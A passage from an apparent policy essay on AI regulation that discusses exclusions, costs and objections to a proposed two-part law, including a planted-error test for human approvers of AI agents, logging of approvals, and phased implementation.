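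The exclusion depends on where the weights came from. If the company trained a model on its past hires and copied the weights into the spreadsheet, a trained model would be producing the ranking, and Part 2 would apply. An inspector could ask who chose the weights and when, and a company that couldn't answer wouldn't get the exclusion.

### Costs and objections

At five minutes a case, 100 test cases a year would take each reviewer a little over eight hours. Somebody would also have to prepare convincing errors and withdraw them before they do any damage, which is easier for frozen refunds than for medical treatment. The logs would record how quickly employees work, and employers might use them to make people work faster. That would defeat much of the purpose, so the law would have to restrict what else companies may do with the logs.

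A small manufacturer might object to strict duties for spending its own money. If the agent buys too many brake pads, the company bears most of the loss, so it already has good reason to be careful. This is a good objection, and legislators could meet it by counting only the spending of other people's money. Part 1 would then no longer cover the agent at all, even though the agent chooses brake parts for bicycles that other people ride. Product safety law may be a better place to address that risk than a rule about AI.

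A stronger objection from supporters of developer liability is that if approval can take a system out of Part 1, companies still have some reason to prefer human approval to an automated check that catches more errors. The planted-error test reduces this problem by excluding careless approvers, but doesn't remove it. The law could relax the strict duties for any safeguard, human or automated, that catches enough errors. But an automated check can share blind spots with the agent it examines, and a company that chose the planted errors itself might choose ones its check was good at finding, so an outside body would have to write them.

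Part 2 also has the same weakness as the laws on hiring, because each company first decides for itself whether the rule covers it. Wrong decisions would be harder to hide if suppliers gave the regulator a list of customers that use their products for hiring, lending or health care, though suppliers would probably object.

The two parts don't have to take effect together. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, and a test that could move a system into a stricter class might need as long. Companies could begin logging much sooner, since many agents already record prompts and approvals. A year of those records would help the regulator set the minimum catch rate and estimate how many approval steps would fail.
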